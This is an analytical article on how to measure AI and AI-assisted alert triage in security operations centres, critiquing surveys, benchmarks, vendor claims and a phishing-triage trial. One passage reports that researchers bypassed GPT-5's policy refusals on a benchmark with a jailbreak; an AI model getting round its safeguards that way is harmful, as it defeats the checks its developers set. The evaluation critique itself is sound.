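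Even so, SANS's summary of *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) says that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The summary credits both figures to the 2025 SANS survey, but neither appears in the survey report, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, and Fuchs's own abstract credits only the two-thirds figure to the survey. The "nearly half" figure is best treated as unsourced. The paper also calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. Its sponsor is TandemTrace, whose platform it uses to illustrate its case.

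Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat detection products, surveyed 1,450 security practitioners and decision-makers and published the results in February. Respondents reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day, of which 63% went unaddressed, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. A Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, a company with an AI product for SOCs, produced the same share. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organisation in the Ponemon survey received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37%.

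In a survey for a third vendor, Prophet Security, 250 professionals said their organisations left a much lower share of alerts uninvestigated, 28% on average (Davison, 2026, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*). These organisations were also smaller or had tools that raised fewer alerts, with a median of roughly 100 a day according to Prophet's own account (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds no standard benchmark and reported volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, so an average across SOCs is a poor guide to any one of them.

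All of these numbers come from survey answers, not SOC logs, and simple arithmetic shows that some are implausible. Ponemon's average organisation has seven people managing alerts. If they investigate 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, each gets through about 229 a day, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. Prophet's respondents said an investigation takes about 75 minutes. At that pace, the same seven people could investigate 45 alerts a day, about 1% of the total. The respondents must mean different things by "investigate", from a glance at the alert to a full search of the logs.

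Vectra's figures over time are also hard to explain by capacity alone. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* describes an earlier Vectra survey with 4,484 alerts a day, 67% of which were not dealt with. Analysts therefore handled about 1,480 a day, compared with about 1,110 in the latest survey. If too few analysts were the only problem, a one-third drop in alerts should have allowed them to open a much larger share. The surveys had different respondents and multiplying their averages gives only rough estimates, but the figures give little reason to expect that analysts will automatically open a much larger share when there are fewer alerts.

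A count of unopened alerts also excludes those that disabled detection rules would have raised. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled rules, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the resulting alerts. Disabling a rule can lower the share of alerts left uninvestigated even if that rule was the only one that would have detected an attack.

A SOC can find its own rate of unopened alerts without a survey. If its ticket system records when somebody opens an alert, it can count the alerts that have no such record after, say, 24 hours. It should count automatic closures separately, because a rule or an AI system may close an alert that nobody has read.

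### Fast times and wrong decisions

According to Crowley's 2026 report, the most common SOC metric is the number of incidents handled, which 70% of respondents cited. It has ranked first for ten years, but Crowley objects that it "measures volume, not value". About 150 respondents answered the survey's questions on metrics.

Delay is a better measure than a count of incidents, since an attacker can do more damage in ten hours than in ten minutes. But delay is easy to reduce without improving triage. A system that closes all 3,000 alerts on arrival has a time to triage of almost zero, no backlog and an uninvestigated rate of 0%, but it misses all 30 attack-related alerts.

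A SOC's measured delays can be misleading even when analysts close no alerts carelessly. Suppose the overloaded team always opens the newest alert first. The 840 alerts it opens may have waited only a few minutes, so their average wait looks excellent, but the other 2,160 never get a decision. Because these are more than half of all alerts, the median time to decision across all alerts is undefined.

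Two studies by Microsoft, which sells AI tools for security teams, show what such measures can and can't establish in live operations. The first, now mainly of historical interest, is *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), which studied 95,522 incidents, or groups of related alerts. It matched organisations that adopted a generative AI tool with similar ones that didn't, and compared how their resolution times changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to both groups. For example, if resolution times fell from ten hours to six for adopters and from ten to eight for the matched group, the method would attribute only two of the four hours saved to the tool.

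In the third month after adoption, resolution time was 30.13% lower than expected from the comparison. The result was barely significant (p = 0.0487), and the first two months showed no significant effect. Organisations also chose whether to adopt the tool. An organisation that bought it while hiring better analysts would get faster for both reasons, and matching can't fully separate the two effects. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved differences of this kind prevent a causal conclusion.

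That study started timing when an analyst opened the incident, so it did not measure how long incidents waited or how many nobody opened. It also did not measure accuracy, so analysts who saved time by checking less would have looked as productive as analysts who worked more efficiently.

The second study came closer to measuring accuracy. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) measured four outcomes: the number of alerts per incident, the probability that a team reopens a closed incident, the time to classify an alert about possible data loss, and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies. They report improvements in all four, but only reopening is evidence of whether decisions were right. In the filtered data, adopters' incidents were 68% less likely to be reopened. Without the filtering, the reduction was 19% and not statistically significant.

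Even a solid drop in reopenings would be ambiguous. A team reopens an incident only when someone notices a reason to, so an attack that everyone overlooks counts as a successful closure. If AI assistance led analysts to check less, reopenings could fall while missed attacks rose.

Faster triage can help the overloaded SOC catch more attacks even if recall falls somewhat. If handling time fell by 30%, from ten minutes to seven, its analysts could triage 1,200 alerts in their 140 hours instead of 840. Taking alerts in random order with the same 79% recall, they would catch 32% of attack-related alerts, up from 22%. The gain would disappear if the faster pace lowered their recall to 55%. A SOC that measures only time can't tell whether faster triage is catching more attacks.

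### Recall within a fixed budget

A better measure is recall within a daily budget of false positives, which shows how many attacks the SOC finds for a fixed amount of wasted work. An evaluator sorts the day's alerts from most to least suspicious and goes down the list until the number of harmless alerts reaches the budget. Recall is the share of the day's attack-related alerts that rank above that point.

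With the same 3,000 alerts and a budget of 100 false positives, if 21 of the 30 attack-related alerts rank above the hundredth harmless one, recall within the budget is 70%, and reviewing all 121 alerts takes about 20 hours. A system that closes every alert no longer scores well, and neither does one that escalates every alert. Giving every alert the same verdict provides no ranking, so the alerts come in random order and only about one of the 30 would appear before the budget runs out.

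Other studies set a budget for the total number of items to investigate. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) uses Recall@K, the share of confirmed attack alerts that rank in the first K. *ADSAGE* (2020), which detects insider threats, similarly budgets the number of users an organisation investigates each day. A total budget corresponds more directly to analysts' hours, but it limits recall during a large attack. If 300 alerts are attack-related and K is 100, even a perfect ranking can reach only 33%. Attack-related alerts don't count towards a false-positive budget, although analysts still need time to open them.

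Averaging daily results can also hide bad days. *ADSAGE* calculates recall for each day and then takes the mean, ignoring days without malicious activity. A day with one attack-related alert counts as much as a day with 300. Pooling all the alerts would instead let the largest attack dominate the score. A SOC should report both figures, and should also count false positives on days without malicious activity, since analysts have to review those alerts too.

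*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection, points out that when alerts are ranked at the end of the day, later alerts can determine which earlier ones fit within the budget. Analysts can't rank a real queue this way, because nobody knows in the morning how suspicious the afternoon's alerts will be. A realistic test therefore chooses the threshold on older data, applies it unchanged to newer data, and reports how often the daily count of false positives exceeds the budget. In one simulation, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that such a threshold kept most of the recall but didn't enforce the daily limit.

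An alert's position within the budget also matters, because an attacker keeps working while the alert waits. The Recall@K study also reports the mean rank of the attack alerts, which a SOC can convert into a delay. If the overloaded team spreads its 840 alerts evenly over 24 hours, it opens 35 an hour. In a queue that is already full, an attack-related alert at position 35 waits an hour and one at position 700 waits 20 hours, although both count equally towards recall.

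## Testing an AI system on alerts by itself

An AI system is easier to test than an analyst because researchers can run it on stored alerts whenever and as often as they like. But published scores for a single model vary widely. In one study, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, judged 75% of alerts correctly on one dataset and 51% on another. A buyer can't interpret such a score without knowing how the researchers built the test.

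### What a fair test needs

The system's input must not include the reference labels or anything that reveals them, such as a severity score or a file named "steal". Public datasets can also expose the answers, because a language model's training data may include the datasets or articles about them.

The test should also require the system to find its own evidence. If the evaluator supplies the few records that matter, the test leaves out much of an analyst's work, which is deciding what to search for and when to stop. Tsegai and colleagues give each agent one alert and a live SIEM to search. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), agents also write their own database queries, but they answer questions about an incident instead of triaging alerts.

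Each alert needs several runs, because a language model can reach different verdicts on the same input and a single run can't show whether its misses are consistent. A system with 90% recall may catch the same nine in ten attack-related alerts every time, or it may catch each one in nine runs out of ten. In the first case, extra runs would catch nothing new. In the second, a SOC could run the system three times and escalate if any run did. If errors were independent across runs, this would cut misses from 10% to 0.1% but raise a 5% rate of false escalations to about 14%.

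The test also needs enough attacks. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall values that are reasonably compatible with a result. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of attack-related alerts in the test, and z is 1.96.

| Attack-related alerts caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
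|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

The formula treats the alerts as independent. A hundred alerts from one port scan are much weaker evidence than a hundred from different attacks, so the interval is often too narrow.

A realistic base rate makes it hard to include enough attacks. At a base rate of 1%, a test with 500 attack-related alerts would need 50,000 alerts, more than anyone will label carefully. The practical solution is to measure recall on a collection rich in attacks and the rate of false escalations on a random sample of ordinary alerts. The evaluator can then calculate precision and investigation load for the SOC's own base rate.

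### High scores from few attacks

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for an agent built on a Mistral model, but the test used only six alerts, all invented. A set of fixed rules had a recall of 0.75 on the same alerts, so four of the six were attacks, and the agent caught one more than the rules did.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Their benchmark, SIABench, has 135 alerts for triage and 25 longer investigations. They generated the alerts by running two detection tools on recorded traffic from two public datasets, then labelled each alert by matching it to traffic already marked as malicious or benign. The AI agent received each alert with a file of about 10,000 network packets, which it could examine with command-line tools before giving a verdict.

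| Model (release) | First dataset: attacks caught | First dataset: harmless alerts closed | First dataset: accuracy | Second dataset: attacks caught | Second dataset: harmless alerts closed | Second dataset: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 98% | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 96% | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 | 88.6% |
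| DeepSeek-Reasoner (2025) | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 89% | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 75% | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 | 51.4% |

GPT-5's second accuracy score is almost no evidence about missed attacks, even though it looks as good as the first. All four models caught four of the five attacks in the second dataset, a recall of 80% with an interval from 38% to 96%. Their accuracy differs only on the harmless alerts. A system that closed all 35 alerts unread would score 85.7%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

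The first dataset is better evidence, but its task may have been easier than triage in a SOC. It stores malicious and benign traffic in separate files, so an agent may have needed only to recognise whether its file contained an attack. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, SIABench also doesn't test whether an agent can decide what to retrieve from the wider logs.

The models did less well on SIABench's longer investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per investigation, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 investigations. Jajodia and colleagues also ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three times on these investigations, using settings meant to produce the same output each time. The results still varied, and a single wrong command could change the final answer. They did not repeat this test on the triage task.

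GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors on some tasks, a problem that accuracy scores don't show. The researchers got past these errors with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. A SOC that won't use jailbreaks has to count refused alerts as uninvestigated.

### What the system can look at

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how much a model's verdict improves when the model can consult the logs. They invented an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour periods of logs from a web server. In one period, an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to break in. In the other, all the activity was harmless.

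In the baseline test, a model saw the alert and a summary with counts of events and the most frequent signatures and network addresses. It then had to answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". The alternative was a workflow with four steps:

1. The model chooses up to four prepared database queries, may write one of its own, and picks keywords to search for in the text logs.
2. Ordinary software runs the searches.
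3. A second call to the model summarises the results.
4. A third call gives the verdict, or sends the case back once for more evidence.

Each cell below gives the number of malicious, uncertain and benign verdicts, in that order, in 100 runs:

| Model (release) | Attack, summary only | Attack, workflow | Harmless, summary only | Harmless, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 0 / 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 86 / 14 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
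| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 0 / 0 / 100 | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 48 / 52 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B (April 2025) | 0 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 37 / 63 | 1 / 14 / 85 |

With the workflow, the share of attack runs called malicious rose from zero to an average of about 93%. The paper's results list 264 of the 400 baseline verdicts as "uncertain", although its text describes the baseline models as calling the attack benign. If a SOC sends uncertain cases to an analyst, the baseline would have closed the attack in 34% of runs and the workflow in just under 2%. This improvement is large, but much smaller than the headline result implies.

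Treating "uncertain" as an escalation also changes which model looks best. GPT-5 mini caught the attack every time, but it never closed the harmless case, so it would have saved analysts no reviews. Its verdicts could still help analysts order their queue, since it answered "malicious" only for the attack. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, never closed the attack and escalated only 11% of the harmless runs.

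The experiment can't show why the workflow helped, because only the workflow could search the logs. The workflow's instructions also listed behaviours to look for, including repeated login failures and scanning, both of which were part of this attack. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model, on the mistaken grounds that the models had the same data both times. A fairer comparison would include a model that could search the same logs without the prescribed steps.

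The 100 runs per model are good evidence of how consistent each model is on this one case, but not of how well it would handle other attacks. A model that reliably detects 286 failed logins may reliably miss less obvious signs of an attack.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, come closer to separating the effect of access to evidence from the effect of how a system organises its work. Their data are several thousand investigations from working SOCs, with each alert labelled as actionable or not. They compared a model that was given only the alert, a single agent with search tools, and CORTEX, a group of agents with the same tools. In CORTEX, one agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven investigation procedures, such as those for new accounts or impossible travel. Other agents collect the evidence, and a final agent writes the report. CORTEX escalates the alert if any of the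 assigned procedures calls for it.

| | Alert only | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on actionable alerts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| F1 on non-actionable alerts | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Share of non-actionable alerts escalated | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Recall, calculated from the rows above | 65% | 69% | 78% |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens (pieces of text processed) per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
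| Median time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

The paper's results tables leave out recall, but we can calculate it from the other figures. If E is the number of wrong decisions, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + E) on actionable alerts and 2TN / (2TN + E) on non-actionable alerts. For CORTEX, this gives TP = 1.77E and TN = 3.07E. The 14.2% rate of false escalations means that FP is 0.51E, which leaves 0.49E for FN. Recall is therefore 1.77 / (1.77 + 0.49), or 78%. The same calculation shows that about 39% of alerts were actionable for each of the three systems, as expected if they judged the same alerts.

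CORTEX therefore missed more than a fifth of the actionable alerts. Tools added about four percentage points of recall, and the group of agents added roughly ten more. The extra ten points can't be attributed to the division of labour alone, because CORTEX also made more searches, processed nearly six times as much text and followed procedures written for these kinds of alerts. The underlying model isn't named in the results, so it's unclear how much a newer one would change them. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

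### Language models and simpler software

Older, cheaper methods may classify alerts as well as a language model does, so a good score alone doesn't show that a SOC needs one. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the University of Gloucestershire. They ran simulated attacks and ordinary activity on six virtual machines and selected 178 of the resulting alerts, 104 of them attack-related. Eight language models classified each alert using only its text and a short instruction, without access to logs.

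The researchers also trained three conventional classifiers on the same alerts. The best was a linear support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes. It used the words in each alert, giving more weight to rarer ones. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the alerts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every alert had been used for testing once.

| System (model version) | Recall | Share of harmless alerts escalated | F1 |
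|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 89.4% | 13.5% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview (February 2025) | 93.3% | 33.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 94.2% | 70.3% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 95.2% | 73.0% | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (late 2025) | 96.2% | 90.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 70.2% | 29.7% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (R1, May 2025) | 55.8% | 10.8% | 0.68 |

Olmo had the highest recall mainly because it escalated nearly everything. Escalating all 178 alerts unread would give an F1 of 0.74, the same as Olmo's and slightly higher than GPT-4.1's. The high F1 scores partly reflect the 58% base rate, which no SOC is likely to see.

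The simple classifier had the best F1, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models received no examples. Most of the attack-related alerts came from one library of test scripts, so the classifier may have learned the vocabulary of those scripts, which would not help it against other attackers. A stronger comparison would train the classifier on older alerts and test every system on later attacks made with different tools. A SOC can't assume that a language model is worth the extra cost until it has run such a test on its own alerts.

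At the prices in the study, processing 3,000 alerts a day would cost about 14 cents daily with GPT-4o mini and $374 with GPT-4.5 Preview. DeepSeek-Reasoner took 86 seconds per alert, so it would need almost three days to process one day's alerts one at a time.

Rieger and colleagues also asked the models to rate each alert's priority, and no model did well. But they scored the ratings against the severity that the detection tools had assigned. By that measure, 136 of the 178 alerts were low priority, including at least 62 that came from attacks. A model that gave one of those 62 a high priority lost marks, even though a SOC might have wanted that rating.

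SIABench also tested DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o mini, but gave them network traffic and tools. DeepSeek-Reasoner caught 94% of attacks in the first dataset and GPT-4o mini caught 86%. The order was reversed in the other study, which gave the models only the alert text. There, DeepSeek-Reasoner caught 56% and GPT-4o mini caught 95%. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek-Reasoner, because DeepSeek has kept that name for successive models. Even so, a model's recall in one setup is a poor guide to its recall in another.

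### The same scores at a base rate of 1%

The studies are easier to compare if their error rates are applied to the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 100 of them attack-related. The SIABench rows combine its two datasets:

| System | Attack-related alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SIABench | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SIABench | 2 | 866 | 10% |
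| Linear support vector machine, Gloucestershire | 11 | 1,338 | 6% |
| CORTEX | 22 | 1,406 | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview, Gloucestershire | 7 | 3,345 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1, Gloucestershire | 4 | 8,964 | 1% |

GPT-5's perfect precision comes from a test with only 80 harmless alerts. With no errors in 80, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, which would mean roughly 450 false escalations and a precision of 17%. Tests need many more harmless alerts than this.

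The results in each row come from different alerts, so the table doesn't rank the systems. It also doesn't show whether any of them is better than human analysts, because none of these studies gave analysts the same alerts. A SOC that has measured its own analysts on a labelled set of alerts can make that comparison by running the AI system on the same set.

All the named language models date from 2024 or 2025, and scores go out of date quickly. On SIABench's investigations, GPT-4o answered an average of 58% of questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 81%. A triage score for a 2025 model may therefore understate what a system sold in late 2026 can do. GPT-5 made only two errors on SIABench's first triage dataset, so that dataset can't show much further progress. Some scores are for models that buyers can no longer use, such as GPT-4.5 Preview, which OpenAI withdrew from its API in July 2025,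 shortly after the Gloucestershire experiment. Vendors should therefore give the exact model version with any test result, and the SOC should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

### Why agreement with analysts is not accuracy

Vendors often report their system's rate of agreement with analysts, which doesn't require independent reference labels. Stellar Cyber, which sells a platform for SOCs, claims 99.7% agreement in 124 days of customer trials. Its press release, which Help Net Security published as *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, calls this an independent study, but the findings come from "customer-submitted end-of-trial reports". Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* describes them as reports that the customers received, which suggests that Stellar Cyber may have written them.

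The two accounts also differ on how many alerts the software judged. According to the press release, it analysed 138,475 alerts and closed 64% of them, which would be about 88,600. The other account gives 8,047 closures as 64% of all verdicts, which implies about 12,570 verdicts. Its 1,875 escalations are 15% of that total, the same percentage as in the press release, so the smaller total fits both percentages. If it is right, the software gave verdicts on only about 9% of the alerts, and neither account explains what happened to the other 126,000.

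The total number of alerts matters because 0.3% disagreement means about 38 alerts out of 12,570 but 415 out of 138,475. If there were 38 disagreements and the analysts were always right, the result would be impressive, because the software's recall would be 98% even if every disagreement were an attack it had closed.

But analysts miss attacks too. Suppose that they judge 10,000 alerts, catch 60 of the 100 that are attack-related and make no mistakes on harmless ones. An AI system that disagrees with them on 30 alerts has 99.7% agreement, whichever alerts those are:

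| The 30 disagreements | Agreement | AI system's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that only the analysts caught | 99.7% | 30% |
| Harmless alerts that only the AI system escalated | 99.7% | 60% |
| Attacks that only the AI system caught | 99.7% | 90% |

A system that made no mistakes would disagree with the analysts on the 40 attacks they missed, so its agreement with them would be only 99.6%. Kappa wouldn't solve this, because it can't detect shared errors.

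Analysts' agreement with the system is informative only if they reach their verdicts without seeing the system's. Neither account says whether analysts at Stellar Cyber's customers did so, and the press release describes the software closing alerts "before a human ever opens them". If analysts could see the software's verdicts when they reviewed those alerts afterwards, some of the 99.7% agreement may reflect their readiness to accept them.

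## Testing analysts who work with AI assistance

Testing an AI system and an analyst separately doesn't determine how well they perform together, because the analyst may catch the system's mistakes, accept them, or overrule the system when it is right. To measure their joint performance, a researcher has to show some analysts the system's verdicts, including wrong ones, and compare their decisions with those of analysts who work without the system.

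### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most informative trial so far concerns phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Emails that employees report as suspicious join a queue, much like alerts from a detection tool. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional analysts to sort such emails into malicious and not malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested.

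Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Information about the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | None |
| Assisted ("Aware" in the paper) | 56 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | Its verdict, a short explanation and its usual accuracy |

Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakened Microsoft's earlier study of resolution times.

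The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing its verdict on some emails and giving each one the explanation the agent had written for a similar email. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. As a result, the agent appeared to have cleared ten malicious emails and flagged five harmless ones.

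Each analyst judged 25 emails:

- four malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged
- one malicious email that it had wrongly cleared
- 19 harmless emails that it had correctly cleared
- one harmless email that it had wrongly flagged

The agent's precision and recall were both 80% in every queue, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Their pay ranged from $35 to $85, depending on a combined ranking of speed and accuracy. Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%. He reports that this did not change the overall findings, but the figures leave out the weakest performers.

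### Productivity with a filtered queue

No analyst in the trial worked under the arrangement that the headline results describe. Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts normally see only the flagged ones. In the trial, the assisted analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono afterwards calculated how they would have done if they had read only the flagged ones. He did this once for an agent that makes no mistakes, as on the 93 real emails, and once for an agent with 80% precision and recall:

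| | Control group, whole queue | Assisted, perfect agent | Assisted, 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Reported gain in F1 | | 77% | 48% |
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Most of the gain in speed comes from the shorter queue. When 11 of 93 emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent reads about 8.5 emails for each malicious one. A perfect agent leaves only malicious emails to read, which alone would let analysts find them 8.5 times as fast. But assisted analysts also spent longer on each malicious email, so the gain is 6.5 times. If 20% of the emails are malicious, there is less to filter out, and the gain falls to 4.0 times with a perfect agent and 3.1 times with an 80% agent.

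The blind group received its emails in the same order but without verdicts, which helps to separate the two causes. From this group's results, Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to the filtering and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The control group read its emails in random order, so a SOC that already has a good filter should expect a smaller improvement.

The productivity measure also ignores the attacks that the agent misses. Its formula for assisted analysts is:

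finds per minute = agent's precision × share of correct flags that analysts confirm / average minutes per flagged email

The score doesn't include the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged one obvious phishing email and cleared the other ten could score as well as one that flagged all 11.

Assuming a perfect agent is also optimistic. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, which gives a 95% interval for its recall of 74% to 100%. That range includes the 80% recall from Microsoft's larger samples, so the results for the agent with 80% recall are a better guide to ordinary use.

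With that agent, the assisted group's recall was 0.70 and the control group's was 0.79. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap was four percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). He concludes that the productivity gains came without a loss of protection, but the trial was too small to establish this. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the true difference that runs from about 16 points worse with assistance to 8 points better. One of Bono's questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of the manual level. A trial would need roughly 2,800 judgements of malicious emails in each group to have a good chance of confirming that. This trial had 280 in the assisted group and 260 in the control group.

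An 80% agent working alone has an F1 of 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 for the agent and analysts together. The analysts' review raised precision from 0.80 to 0.88 because they rejected some false alarms, but lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.70 because they also rejected 12% of the correct flags. On the 93 real emails, where the agent made no mistakes, their review could only add errors. A buyer who compares assisted analysts only with unassisted ones will not see that the agent has a higher F1 alone.

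### When the agent is wrong

The planted mistakes show how much the agent's verdicts influenced the analysts. These figures cover the whole queue, including the emails that the agent had cleared:

| Email and agent's verdict | Assisted analysts who judged it wrongly | Control analysts who judged it wrongly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
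| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, about 26 of the 56 assisted analysts missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group. Their trust in the agent also led them to raise far fewer false alarms when it was right about a harmless email.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect on analysts' errors. Bono takes this as a sign that analysts didn't simply approve whatever the agent flagged, and adds that they spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but only minutes fit the totals for 25 emails.) The evidence on wrong flags is weak because it comes from only five emails, which also misled about half of the control group, and the p-value is compatible with anything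 from a 15-point fall in errors to a 27-point rise.

The 29-point effect of wrong "not malicious" verdicts is much clearer, but the verdict may not explain all of it. Assisted analysts always saw the wrongly cleared email among the last 20, after all the flagged ones, while the control group could see it anywhere in the queue. Assisted analysts may have become less careful late in the queue regardless of the verdict. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate would show whether the order contributed, but the paper compares error rates only between the assisted and control groups.

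The pay scheme also encouraged analysts to accept the agent's verdict. Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. An analyst relying only on that figure could expect 0.95 points for accepting such a verdict and 0.20 for rejecting it (a 5% chance of four points). Rejecting would be the better choice only if a missed attack were more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, as many SOCs would say it is. But the analysts could also read the email, and 83% of the control group recognised the malicious one that way.

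An agent's real mistakes may affect people differently from planted ones. Bono planted mistakes on emails that the agent had classified correctly, and the control group found these emails no harder than the other malicious ones. An email that an agent misclassifies may also be harder for an unassisted analyst, which would make the gap between the two groups smaller.

The analysts' behaviour fits what researchers call automation bias, or over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI system's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Overturning a "not malicious" verdict also takes effort, because the analyst has to find the evidence the agent overlooked.

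The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts do a task from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. The survey suggests that people without a stake in the task may have no reason to check the AI's advice. But Bono's participants were professionals who worked on real emails and earned more for accuracy, and nearly half still accepted the wrong clearance. They were also paid to be fast, and expertise evidently isn't enough protection under that incentive.

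### Analysts who review the whole queue

Many SOCs would want an analyst to look at every email, including those the agent clears. The trial's error rates give a rough estimate of what would happen. Suppose 1,000 reported emails arrive, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It flags 96 of the malicious emails and clears the other 24, and it wrongly flags 24 harmless ones.

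| Arrangement | Emails read | Malicious emails caught | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 1,000 | 99 | 21 | 311 |
| Analysts with the agent, whole queue | 1,000 | 97 | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts with the agent, flagged emails only | 120 | 84 | 36 | 13 |

Across the whole queue, the agent more than halves the number of false alarms but doesn't reduce the number of missed attacks. Compared with unassisted analysts, assisted analysts catch about six more of the malicious emails that the agent flagged but about seven fewer of those it cleared. They still catch 13 of the 24 malicious emails that it cleared. The third arrangement misses all 24 because it automatically closes emails that the agent labels "not malicious".

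(The unassisted analysts' precision is only 24% in this example, compared with 0.42 in the trial, mainly because malicious emails are rarer here. Their recall is 82%, slightly above the 0.79 in the trial's main results. Bono doesn't explain why his two sets of figures differ.)

Whether assistance reduces misses depends on the agent's recall. Let r be that recall. Analysts who read everything then miss:

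- with the agent: 12% × r + 46% × (1 − r)
- without the agent: 18% × r + 17% × (1 − r)

The two are equal when 6 × r = 29 × (1 − r), which gives r = 29/35, or about 83%. When r is lower than that, assistance increases the number of missed attacks.

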